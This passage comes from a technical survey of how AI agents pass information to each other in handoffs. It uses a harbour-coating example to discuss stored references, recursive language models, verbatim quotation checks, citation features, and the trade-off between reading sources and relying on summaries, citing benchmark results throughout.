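They tested the method on two tasks, with 50 runs each. In the first task, one tool computed a grid of 2,097,152 numbers describing a molecule, and a second tool used the grid to find similar molecules. The ordinary agent failed because the grid was far too long for its context window, while the agent with paths completed the task using about 1,200 tokens. In the second task, the agent had to list the ingredients in a safety data sheet. The sheet was short enough for either method, but paths cut average token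 use from 6,411 to 842 and average time from 43 seconds to 11. The team gives no accuracy figures for the ingredient lists.

In these tests the model reads only the final result, which it fetches with a separate tool, and not the grid or the text of the data sheet. That is enough when another tool processes the stored output, but the harbour agent has to read and interpret a sentence from the source. Labate and colleagues leave verbatim access to selected parts of a stored output for future work.

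### Training an agent to use its references

The Memex system adds this step. *Memex(RL)* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the system's summary as a pair, σ = (s, I), where s is a short account of progress and plans, and I is a list of indices, each with a description of what the agent has stored under it. A store D holds the full content. When the agent compresses its context, it writes blocks of text into D and continues from σ alone. When it needs a block back, it requests index i and receives D[i] unaltered.

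To save a passage without retyping it, the agent quotes a few words from its start, middle and end, and the system copies the whole span. The agent can also store notes in its own words, but a reference to those notes leads to another summary. In one example, about 5,400 tokens of work on a software bug become a summary of roughly 300 tokens with six references. The description of one reference mentions the lines where the code behaves inconsistently, so the agent can judge whether the excerpt is relevant before opening it.

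Wang, Chen and colleagues also state when such a summary is good enough. Let M be the full history and π\* the best possible way of choosing actions from it. The summary is sufficient if

π\*(· | M) = μ(· | σ, {D[i] : i ∈ g(σ)}), with |g(σ)| ≤ B

where g selects at most B blocks to open and μ chooses the action. If this holds at every step, the agent loses nothing by working from the summary. Its working context also stays below τ + BL tokens, where τ is the maximum length of the summary and L the maximum length of a block. With 3,000 tokens of coating summaries and two sections of 1,500 tokens each, the limit would be 6,000 tokens.

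The proof is short because the definition assumes the hard part, which is that the summary shows which block matters. It has to show this even when it omits the block's contents, because the function g takes only the summary as input. "40 per cent, see section 4.2" might be enough for the harbour agent, but not if the only mention of the unfinished sea-water test were in an appendix that the summary didn't describe.

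The experiment used a modified version of ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores. An agent could look around a room only once, and the system cut its summaries to 300 tokens, so it often had to retrieve the locations of objects from the store. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, raised the success rate from 24.2 to 85.6 per cent. It also raised the number of stored blocks the agent opened per task from about one to six or seven.

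Both results come from agents with the same store and tools, so the experiment shows that training taught the model to do the task and use its references. It does not show that references work better than a plain summary, because Wang, Chen and colleagues did not test an agent with summaries only. They had also altered the task so that such an agent would have struggled.

### Recursive language models

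A recursive language model goes further by leaving even the user's input outside the context window. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the system loads the text as a variable in an interactive Python session. The main model, called the root, initially receives only basic facts about the text, such as its length and first few words. It then writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces or print part of it. The system shortens printed output, so the root cannot accidentally fill its own context.

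The code can also call another language model on any piece of the text, including inside a loop, and save the answers in new variables. For example, the root could write a loop that asks a submodel, for each of the ten coating reports, what kind of water the laboratory tested in and whether it finished the test. The root would get back ten short answers without loading the reports' 300,000 tokens, which exceed GPT-5's 272,000-token context window.

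Each of these calls is a small handoff, so a submodel queried only about how much a coating reduces corrosion may return "40 per cent" without mentioning the water, as the upstream agent did. But the report is still in the variable, so the root can send a better query once it detects the need for one.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested the design on four tasks. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about collections of code, and BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers lie in several of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires a model to classify almost every entry in a list and combine the results, and OOLONG-Pairs requires it to compare almost every pair of entries. The table gives scores out of 100 for runs with GPT-5. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent.

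| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent that summarises as it reads | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, text in the prompt | 18.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 3.1 |
| OpenCode, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, no submodel calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive model with submodel calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

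The zeros on BrowseComp-Plus reflect inputs of 6 to 11 million tokens, far more than GPT-5 can take in. On the first two tasks, most of the benefit came from moving the text out of the prompt. OpenCode with an ordinary file scored slightly higher than the recursive model on those tasks, and Claude Code, using its own model, had a similar gain on BrowseComp-Plus, from 0 to 84. The submodel calls helped most on the last two tasks, where the answer depends on the meaning of nearly every entry. OOLONG has only 50 questions and OOLONG-Pairs 20, so the four-point lead over OpenCode on OOLONG is weak evidence, though the lead of more than 50 points on OOLONG-Pairs is stronger evidence.

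The comparison with summaries is not entirely fair in the GPT-5 runs, because the team had a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, write the summaries to save money. They don't mention doing this for the open model Qwen3-Coder, where the recursive version led by only 4 to 7 points on the first three tasks, but by about 23 on OOLONG-Pairs.

The design also depends on a model that can program. Qwen3-Coder made many more syntax errors than GPT-5, and its OOLONG score fell from 48 to 26 when its submodels were allowed to make further recursive calls. It also needed an extra instruction to stop it from making thousands of calls for simple tasks. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) keeps the external variable but does not require recursive calls, and focuses on choosing among several candidate programs.

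A follow-up by Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, shows that the benefit varies with the model and the length of the input. Across eight long-text benchmarks, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 30.5 on its own and 46.1 as a recursive model, while the weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 22.6 to 15.3. On ExpertLongBench, where the inputs average 31,000 tokens, even the stronger model scored higher with the text in its prompt (58.2) than as a recursive model (53.1). One coating report is about that long, so an agent that needs most of a single report may do better to read it whole.

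Training raised the stronger model's average to 58.5. The share of runs in which it called a submodel rose from 43 to 97 per cent, and the share that hit the limit of 40 turns fell from 33 to 1 per cent. The training tasks were artificial, but another model designed them after studying examples from the same eight benchmarks, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar work. Commercial products have adopted parts of the design. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab cite the "dynamic workflows" that Anthropic added to Claude Code in 2026.

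### How references fail

A reference fails if the material no longer exists when the next agent opens it. IBM's wrappers keep outputs in temporary memory while the agent runs, and a Python variable lasts only as long as its session. Either would work for an agent that orders the coating within the same run, but not for one that starts the next morning. A model can also break a reference by miscopying it. The paths in IBM's published example end in 36 letters, digits and hyphens, which the model has to reproduce exactly. Memex uses readable names, which are easier to copy but easier to confuse when two differ only in their last digit.

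A stale reference is harder to notice than a dead one because it returns text that looks right instead of an error. Suppose the laboratory finishes its sea-water test and replaces the report at the same address. An agent that follows the old locator may reach a different paragraph, or find a figure that the upstream agent never saw. The agent can detect the change by comparing hashes. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* avoids the problem by never replacing its unalterable objects. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* has a similar rule for software. A corrected version gets a new identity, and the version that failed its test stays unchanged.

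A saved copy can also be out of date because a newer report exists. The old report is still the right one for checking whether the upstream agent summarised it faithfully, but the harbour agent also needs to be told about the newer one. A read tool can do both by returning the version the locator specifies, along with a notice of any later version.

The locator can also be too narrow. If it points to a single table cell, the agent may get "40" without the column heading "fresh water". This can happen with IBM's wrappers, which store each named value a tool returns under its own path. A report stored that way could have one path for the reduction and another for the type of water. Splitting text into fixed-length pieces causes a similar problem. One example in the instructions for recursive language models cuts the text into ten equal parts, which could separate a result from the sentence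 that qualifies it. Returning the whole section, with table headings and footnotes, uses more tokens but makes either problem less likely.

A search can miss a passage that is in the report. If the tool matches exact words, an agent that searches for "sea water" will not find a report that says "marine immersion" or "3.5% NaCl". Zhang, Kraska and Khattab found that without submodels to read each line, Qwen3-Coder fell back on keyword rules in the OOLONG tasks. GPT-5, also without submodels, scored 36, below the 44 it achieved by reading the text directly. Searching by similarity of meaning helps with synonyms, but Wang, Chen and colleagues warn that it becomes unreliable when a store holds many near-duplicates, as ten reports on similar coatings would. An empty result is therefore weak evidence that a report contains no sea-water data, and it is no evidence if the agent searched the wrong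 place. Anthropic's engineers give the example of an agent that searches the web for something that exists only in a company's Slack messages.

The next agent may also lack permission to open the source. The upstream agent might have read the coating reports through the purchasing department's laboratory account, which the harbour agent cannot use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes this as normal in large organisations, where no single identity has access to everything. Agents do not reliably anticipate such gaps in access. Yan reports that managing agents in Cognition's system wrongly assumed they shared state with the agents they had started, and that correcting this took dedicated work.

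Copying every report into a shared store would solve the access problem but could expose material that the next agent isn't allowed to see. A safer system checks permissions each time an agent opens a reference, and confirms before the handoff that the recipient can open the references it needs. Its error messages should also distinguish a forbidden report from a missing one, so that the harbour agent can decide whether to request access or look for another copy.

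## Passing exact quotations and unaltered messages

A reference helps only if the next agent opens it, but an exact quotation is already in the handoff. The handoff also includes the summary, because ten quoted sentences would be hard to use without an explanation of where they belong.

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) offers some evidence for sending source material along with a summary. In its system, each subagent sends a message containing an account of its progress, a request, and the tool observations that support them. Removing any one of these components reduced success on GAIA2, a set of test tasks for agents. Removing the observations reduced it most, though each result averages only two runs.

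### Checking that the words are in the source

In the coating case, the upstream agent attaches to each claim in its summary a passage copied from the report, with a locator such as "coating-07, version 1, section 4.2". Before the handoff, a program opens that version of the report and searches the section for the exact passage. If the program finds it, it sends the quotation on with the summary; otherwise, it can return the claim to the upstream agent or mark it as unverified. The comparison doesn't use a language model, so it takes very little compute and gives the same result every time.

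The locator matters because a phrase like "40 per cent" may occur several times in one report. *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of marking a passage. Copied text is simple but ambiguous when an expression repeats. Character positions avoid that ambiguity, but a model that writes them can make mistakes with spaces and punctuation. The paper's pipeline therefore has a model copy the text, finds the copy in the court's judgment and wraps the original words in a numbered tag. Later steps cite the number instead of copying the words again.

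Models do not always copy exactly. In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) had six models answer 67 veterinary questions and quote excerpts from research articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro's excerpts appeared word for word on the cited lines 93.3 per cent of the time, compared with 88.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, 80.2 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 41.5 per cent for Mistral Small 4. Most mismatches were formatting differences or faithful paraphrases, except that Mistral Small 4 also fabricated all or part of more than 14 per cent of its excerpts.

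A check that requires each quotation to match one unbroken passage rejects many honest quotations. *GRACE* (2026), which presents a set of questions on Canadian law, reports that its model often joined the opening words of a provision to one of its subparagraphs and left out the text between. Such a check would have marked these valid quotations as fabricated, so *GRACE* accepts them if every fragment occurs verbatim in the act.

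That tolerance can let misleading quotations pass. For example, the coating report contains the sentence "Corrosion fell by 40 per cent in fresh water; sea-water exposure is not yet complete". The quotation "Corrosion fell by 40 per cent … sea-water exposure is … complete" would pass because every fragment comes from that sentence, but it reverses the meaning. Approximate matching carries a similar risk. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses whether research papers are new, accepts a quotation if its word-matching score exceeds 0.6, a threshold so low that a quotation missing the word "not" could pass.

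In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) use approximate matching more safely. When a model's quotation differs from the document by a few words, their program looks for the most similar passage and substitutes the document's text, so the reader gets the source's wording even if the model copied it badly.

### What a match leaves open

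A matching quotation proves that the words appear at that place in that version of the report. The claim may still not follow from those words, and nearby text may qualify them.

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often quotations fail to fully support the claims they accompany. Fourteen models answered 222 artificial clinical questions from four practice guidelines and attached quotations to their claims. A program checked the wording of the quotations, allowing for formatting differences and ellipses, and a language model then judged whether they supported every point of the claim. The last column shows the result after the team searched the same guideline sections for better quotations. All figures are percentages of each model's claims.

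| Model | Has a verbatim quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | After a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Claude Opus 5 copied quotations almost perfectly, but they fully supported little more than a third of its claims. The model rarely made things up, but it quoted too little. The judge found at least partial support for 97.7 per cent of its claims, and the missing evidence was usually in sections the model had already read.

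This test would probably not catch the coating error, because "Cuts corrosion by 40 per cent" follows completely from the quotation "Corrosion fell by 40 per cent". The judge in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' study received the question, the claim and its quotations but not the rest of the guideline. A judge given only that quotation from the coating report would have little reason to object. The harbour agent likewise has a figure, a verified quotation and a precise locator without the rest of the report, and it orders the coating before anyone has finished testing it in sea water.

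### Adding the surrounding text

If the program extends every matched passage to the full sentence before sending it, the harbour agent reads "in fresh water; sea-water exposure is not yet complete" and has reason not to rely on the 40 per cent figure. The upstream agent does not have to identify the condition as important, because the program adds the text automatically. Extending to the paragraph would also cover a report that mentions fresh water one sentence later. Neither extension helps if the condition appears only in the methods section ten pages earlier, so the quotation still needs its locator.

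A single quoted phrase is often too short, as court judgments show. In one drink-driving case that Knap and colleagues describe, police took two breath tests about half an hour apart, with readings of 1.27 and 1.09 milligrams per litre. Quoting either number alone would be accurate, but a reader needs the surrounding words to know which test it came from.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, tested how much text a citation should cover. They divided documents into chunks of 1 to 32 sentences, had four open-weight models cite the chunks, and compared only statements that cited similar total amounts of text. Chunks of four to eight sentences gave the best citations in 12 of 16 comparisons, and the smallest available chunks were never best. Citation quality was 2 to 97 per cent higher with the best chunk size than with the smallest (median 40), while answer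 correctness hardly changed.

Part of that gain may come from the scoring, which counts a whole chunk as relevant if any part of it is. The study also measured how well models choose citations, not how well another agent acts on them. A paragraph is a sensible default for a handoff, but nobody has shown it is the best length.

Even a quotation that includes its condition can mislead. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models true statements about the wrong entity, date or place, each with its scope stated. On questions the models had answered correctly without help, one such statement led them to the matching wrong answer in 29.3 per cent of cases. That fell to 0.9 per cent when the models also received a passage giving the right answer.

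The coating's fresh-water result resembles the true statement with the wrong scope. A sea-water result would be the corrective passage, but the laboratory does not have one yet. The best available text is the note that the test is unfinished, and it is unclear how much protection that note gives. The models were also fairly small, at 8 to 32 billion parameters, and answered with a single letter without reasoning first. Telling them to use only applicable context and otherwise abstain roughly halved the errors, mainly because they declined to answer more often. This instruction lowered accuracy even when the right passage was present, but declining would be correct for the harbour order.

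### Letting software copy the words

Some model providers now build quotation into their services. The developer Simon Willison traces the idea to Matt Yeung's "Deterministic Quoting", in which software copies the passage so that the model cannot alter it. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that splits a text into sentences and has the model point to one or more of them. Software then returns those sentences with their location, as character positions for plain text or page numbers for PDFs. Anthropic does not charge for the quoted text as model output. Strands Agents' *strands.types.citations*, modelled on Amazon's Bedrock service, also locates a quotation by document number and character positions.

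Sentence splitting would have helped with the coating, because the model cannot cut "in fresh water" off the end of a sentence if the smallest unit it can cite is the whole sentence. A developer can also supply custom blocks, such as a results table with its headings and footnotes, and the service will cite those instead.

Anthropic has described these citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers", which rules out invented passages, but a cited passage may still be irrelevant and some claims may have no citation. Anthropic warns that asking for only JSON, a structured data format, may produce few citations or none. Agents often pass on their findings as JSON, so a developer may need to ask for one line of plain text per finding and convert the lines to JSON afterwards. The feature also cannot cite images or scanned pages, so a corrosion figure that appears only in a chart would have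 no quotation.

Yeginbergen and colleagues show that a model can copy text exactly and still choose the wrong passage. In one version of their method, the software limits the model's next words to those that continue a passage in the document, so any quotation it accepts is verbatim. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with expert-marked evidence, two small models using this method scored only 17 and 21 out of 100 for agreement with the marked passages. The citations also favoured the documents that came first, with 81.8 per cent going to the first two of five. An agent with the same bias might quote mostly from the first few coating reports it read.

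### Choosing the quotations before writing

An upstream agent that writes its claim first may then look for a source sentence that seems to fit. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch et al., 2024) reverses the order. A model first copies relevant passages, and a program locates them in the source and drops any it cannot find. The model then groups the passages, one group for each planned sentence, and writes each sentence from its group. The selected passages become the citations.

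Human annotators compared the results with those of a method that cited whole documents. The share of fully supported sentences rose from 87.6 to 94.4 per cent in question answering but fell from 89.3 to 79.9 per cent in summaries of several documents. Checking took less time in both cases, at 35 seconds instead of 59 for answers and 22 instead of 47 for summaries. The comparison somewhat disadvantages short quotations, because a whole document is more likely to contain supporting evidence. Of the 109 sentences without full support, about 42 per cent had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same or an adjacent sentence of the source.

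Short quotations can also make questions easier for a model to answer. In *LLMQuoter* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 88.5 per cent of questions correctly from quotations and 75.8 per cent from the full text. A one-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 24.4 per cent with the full text to 62.2 per cent with quotations. These models are old, and the stronger one gained less. The test also supplied ideal quotations, which a real upstream agent cannot be relied on to provide.

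Later systems use both orders. *VeriCite* (2025) drafts an answer with citations and then discards statements that the retrieved passages do not support. Knap and colleagues select passages first and then turn them into dates, measurements and categories. On drink-driving judgments, 52 per cent of their extracted values were correct with the original instructions and 70 per cent with revised ones. At least some of the difficulty seems to be in specifying what to look for.

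The same applies to the coating. If a model selects only "Corrosion fell by 40 per cent", the sentence it writes from that passage will probably omit that the tests were in fresh water, whichever step came first. Requiring a passage on the test conditions alongside every result would help more.

### Forwarding an agent's message unchanged

An agent can also pass on another agent's message without rewriting it. This avoids a second paraphrase but doesn't restore anything the first one left out. Suppose a subagent reads the coating report and writes "cuts corrosion by 40 per cent", and its supervisor forwards those words to the harbour agent. The message still omits the fresh-water condition. If the subagent had included the condition, forwarding the message unaltered would have kept it.

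LangChain, which makes software for building agents, tried this in June 2025. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures* (Fu-Hinthorn, 2025) describes a test with GPT-4o on 100 retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, modified to include distracting tools and instructions from unrelated fields such as restaurants and car repair. In one design, a supervisor delegated each request to a subagent, and only the supervisor could answer the customer. The first version performed poorly. Fu-Hinthorn attributes most of its problems to the supervisor restating messages between the subagents and the customer, since it sometimes paraphrased the subagents incorrectly.

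LangChain then gave the supervisor a tool that sends a subagent's reply straight to the customer. It also removed the supervisor's routing messages from what the subagents read, and tried different names for the delegation tool. Together, these changes raised performance by nearly 50 per cent, but Fu-Hinthorn gives no separate figure for each, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from forwarding. Even the improved supervisor scored slightly lower and used more tokens than a design in which subagents answered customers directly, which Fu-Hinthorn again attributes to the supervisor's restatements.

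The tasks also suited forwarding, because each needed only one subagent. Choosing a coating requires comparing ten messages, so an agent has to combine them. GPT-4o is several generations old, so the test is weak evidence of how often a current supervisor misquotes its subagents.

A supervisor that only forwards messages can also miss the chance to ask useful questions. For example, one that knows about the harbour might ask the subagent about sea water before passing the answer on. It can still do that and attach the original message to its own summary. Software can then recheck any quotations at each handoff, since the stored reports have not changed.

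### Requiring a quotation for each verdict

*A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether treatment notes justify the items on a medical bill. Ordinary code applies the fee catalogue's rules on quantities and mutually exclusive items. A language model then judges each item as supported, contradicted or missing required information, and each verdict depends on the quotation given with it.

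A verdict of support or contradiction needs a verbatim passage from the notes. Without one, the software records the decision basis as incomplete and cannot approve the bill. A missing-information verdict has no passage to quote, so the model lists the absent details instead. *OpenNovelty* requires verified evidence only for a judgment that earlier work refutes a paper's novelty, so a missing quotation counts in the paper's favour.

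Hölter and colleagues compared the contract with a baseline in which the same model judged the whole bill in one request, without quotations or separate rule checks. They ran four models once each on 36 invented cases. A wrong approval means the system accepted a bill it should not have.

| Model | Correct, baseline | Correct, contract | Wrong approvals, baseline | Wrong approvals, contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
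| gemma4:31b | 35 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| medgemma:27b | 19 | 22 | 14 | 5 |
| qwen3:14b | 32 | 33 | 2 | 0 |
| qwen3:4b | 32 | 28 | 0 | 1 |

Agreement with the reference answers fell for gemma4:31b and qwen3:4b and rose for the other two models. It most clearly helped medgemma:27b, which had wrongly approved many bills under the baseline. The contract changes several things at once, so the quotation rule is not responsible for every difference.

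Across all four models and two versions of the system, the rule overturned 21 verdicts, 19 of which had been right, so it mostly caught failures to quote rather than failures of judgment. In one case, where the notes explicitly recorded that an examination had not taken place, gemma4:31b correctly found a contradiction but supplied no quotation, and the rule changed the result from a rejection to "not evaluable". That error would take up a reviewer's time rather than lead to a wrong payment.

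The check is also easy to satisfy, since any passage from the notes with at least one letter or digit can pass, however irrelevant. In a similar system for coatings, "Corrosion fell by 40 per cent" would pass as evidence that the product suits a harbour.

The contract also gives the model a list of details that the notes must contain for each item, and this part is more promising for the coating. When Hölter and colleagues removed these lists, the models recognised missing information less often. Of the 14 items that lacked a required detail, gemma4:31b recognised 13 with the lists and 7 without them. The counts were 5 and 0 for medgemma:27b, 14 and 11 for qwen3:14b, and 12 and 11 for qwen3:4b. A coating handoff could include a required field for a quotation about the type of water. The upstream agent would then have to look for a sea-water result and report that it was missing, even if nobody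 had yet mentioned a harbour.

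## When reading the source is worth its context cost

Reading the source is worthwhile when the agent would overlook less in it than a summary would leave out. If the harbour agent read all ten coating reports instead of the summaries, it would have the fresh-water condition in its context, along with 300,000 tokens of other text. Models overlook things in long texts, so it could still miss the condition.

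### Why a summary cannot hold more than its source

The data processing inequality, which *ConCise* applies to a series of summaries, also covers a single handoff. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use it to compare one agent that has all the material with a team that passes messages. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context, and M a message that an upstream agent writes from C. If the writer knows nothing about Y beyond what C contains, then

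I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

so the message can reveal at most as much about the answer as the full context does. An agent with C could always write M itself and answer from that, so its lowest achievable error rate can't be higher than that of an agent with only M.

Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, yes and no, and the source settles it. The source then carries one bit about the answer. If an upstream agent reports the answer correctly 90 per cent of the time, the reader's remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits, so the message carries 0.53 bits. If a second agent relays that message with the same reliability, the final answer is right when both agents are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The message then carries 0.32 bits, and after a third agent relays it, 0.20 bits. An agent that reads the source gets the full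 bit, regardless of how many agents relayed the answer before it.

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, calculate what such a handoff costs. Their decision maker gives a probability for each possible answer and pays a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. Let H be everything the upstream agent had. If the decision maker sees only M, its lowest achievable average penalty rises by

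I(Y; H | M)

which is the information H still holds about Y for someone who already knows M. In the yes-or-no example, the first handoff costs 0.47 bits and the second another 0.21. Losses along a chain add up, so the total is 0.68.

The loss depends on which question Y stands for. Leaving out "in fresh water" loses nothing if the question is about a lake, but a great deal if it is about a harbour. Ao and colleagues therefore argue that transcript length and the number of agents are poor measures of what a handoff loses.

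Their formula also assumes an ideal reader, who knows how often upstream agents drop conditions and would treat a bare "40 per cent" with suspicion. The harbour agent will probably take the figure at face value, so its actual loss can be larger than the formula gives. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates these two problems: information missing from a message, and errors in using the information it contains.

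Even perfectly accurate probabilities can leave out what the next agent needs. Suppose two agents each hold a random number, 0 or 1, and the answer is yes if the numbers match. Each agent can only report a 50 per cent chance of yes. Both reports are correct, but an agent that reads only the reports still has to guess. It could work out the answer if it had the two numbers.

Ao and colleagues' framework also provides a formal case for re-grounding. Adding evidence to a summary never raises the lowest achievable loss, so an ideal reader does at least as well with the summary and opened source passages as with the summary alone. Rereading the summary brings no such benefit, because it adds no evidence.

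This doesn't mean a real agent should always read everything. An upstream agent that runs its own test or search while writing adds information that C did not contain, which violates the inequality's first assumption. According to *PACE* (2026), Tran and Kiela's conclusion also requires that both systems use the same number of reasoning tokens and that the single agent reason as well over a long context as over a short one.

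### Tests with equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with several kinds of team on questions from the FRAMES and MuSiQue datasets, which require combining several facts. Each team had the same total thinking budget as the single agent, divided among its members. In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps, workers take them in turn and pass messages forward, and a final agent writes the answer. In the debate team, two agents answer and then criticise each other. The table shows average accuracy over both datasets and four models (Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

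| Thinking budget | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 tokens | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, no system produced useful reasoning. Above that, the single agent kept a lead of about four points over the sequential team, though debate nearly caught up. Both the teams and the single agent sometimes lost a correct answer they had already found. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, the single agent was right and the sequential team wrong on 124 questions, and in 23 of those the right answer had appeared in the team's reasoning. Only the team was right on another 72 questions, and in 9 of those the single agent had found the right answer and then dropped it.

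These questions are short, so the results are better evidence about dividing up the reasoning than about reading 300,000 tokens. The Gemini budgets are also approximate, because the researchers could request a limit on the model's thinking but could not count it exactly.

The handoffs in Ao and colleagues' experiment lost far more. GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7 per cent of 200 four-option questions correctly when it saw them directly. Accuracy fell to 41.2 per cent with a chain of two agents and 22.5 per cent with five, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The later agents never saw the question, and in the three-agent version the first had instructions to analyse it without answering. This is a deliberately poor handoff, so the drop is weak evidence of how much a reasonable summary would lose. On a subset of 50 questions, a chain of three scored 58.1 per cent when the agents passed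 on prose and 75.2 per cent when they passed on a probability for each option.

The same team gave single agents a search tool. Searching Wikipedia did not help with the ordinary questions, where accuracy was 87.2 per cent with it and 90.7 per cent without. On questions about 200 invented entities, a lookup tool raised accuracy from 24.3 to 82.7 per cent. Source access helps most when the source contains information the model cannot get any other way, as an unpublished laboratory report does.

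Tran and Kiela also tested what happens when the single agent cannot use its context well. In tests with Qwen3-30B, they replaced some of the context's tokens with a mask symbol or random tokens. The single agent did better when 30 per cent of the tokens were replaced, and the sequential team did better at 70 per cent. When they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent's lead shrank but did not disappear. This second test is probably closer to reading a stack of similar coating reports, although a few added sentences are far less text than 300,000 tokens.

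Let C̃ be the part of the context that the model effectively uses. The inequality guarantees that neither C̃ nor M holds more information about Y than C does, but either could hold more than the other. A good summary can therefore give the harbour agent more information about Y than it would have extracted from the full reports.

### How accuracy falls as the context grows

Most models lose accuracy in long contexts, but some lose much more than others. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. Up to 128,000 tokens, most models lost a roughly constant amount of accuracy each time the length doubled. Beyond that, accuracy diverged sharply between models, and for some it dropped abruptly. Models that reason before answering scored higher on average at every length.

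*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports results for a task close to the harbour agent's. Increasing the length of the documents from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens lowered accuracy by a median of 10.4 percentage points across 26 models, and only one model's accuracy did not fall. Most models also became more likely to invent details about things the documents never mention. For GLM 4.5 Air, that rate rose from 3.4 to 12.4 per cent. An agent searching ten reports for a sea-water result that does not exist could likewise invent one.

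How much a long context hurts accuracy depends on the kind of question as well as the length. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) found that added irrelevant text did little harm on SQuAD, where one passage contains the answer, but much more on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine passages. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), leading models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several baseline tasks, most of them 128,000 tokens long, but their scores fell sharply as the tasks became harder. Finding one corrosion figure is like the easy questions, while comparing ten coatings under the right conditions is more like the hard ones.

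Some losses appear at much shorter lengths. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that accuracy was typically lower at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens than at 2,000, even when the text contained the right evidence, although Qwen3-32B was fairly stable. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers. All three lost accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens and made least use of evidence in the middle of the text. An agent given ten reports might therefore make less use of the coating report if it came fifth.

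Agents that gather their own text have the same difficulty. On *LOCA-bench* (2026), most models solved over 70 per cent of tasks when the description of their environment was 8,000 tokens long, but accuracy fell quickly as the description grew. With longer descriptions, leading models such as GPT-5.2 did two to three times as well as open-source ones.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) cites two studies from 2025 with similar findings. Modarressi and colleagues found that eleven of thirteen models scored less than half as well at 32,000 tokens as they did on short texts. Du and colleagues found that accuracy fell with length even when the model had located the relevant passage. The newest models across these tests are GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, so the loss may be smaller in models released since.

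An agent that writes summaries also has to read long texts, but it can read one 30,000-token report at a time, while a harbour agent that receives all ten reports in full has to reason over them together. Much of the benefit of summarising may therefore come from splitting up the reading.

### A model of the trade-off

Anchan and Sen put the two costs into one formula. A task is a chain of L steps, and it succeeds only if every step does. A step fails with probability ε(c), where c is the number of tokens in the model's context. They convert this to a penalty,

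g(c) = −ln(1 − ε(c))

because penalties add up over a task while probabilities multiply. If the total penalty is G, the chance of success is e^−G. A penalty of 0.02 therefore means a success rate of about 98 per cent.

One agent doing the whole task starts with c₀ tokens of instructions and gains k tokens at every step, so at step t it reads c₀ + kt. The alternative uses a new agent for every step. Each reads the instructions, a summary of s tokens and the k tokens of its own step. The attention tax at step t is the extra penalty for reading the long history:

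a_t = g(c₀ + kt) − g(c₀ + s + k)

The handoff tax, h, is the extra penalty from working with a summary instead of the full history, after allowing for the difference in length. (Ganz and colleagues instead use the phrase for the penalty of taking over from a different model.) One can measure h by running the same steps from the summary and from the full history, subtracting the full-history penalty from the summary penalty, and adding back the attention tax from the longer history.

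New agents do better when the attention taxes they avoid add up to more than the handoff taxes they pay:

a₂ + a₃ + … + a_L > (L − 1)h

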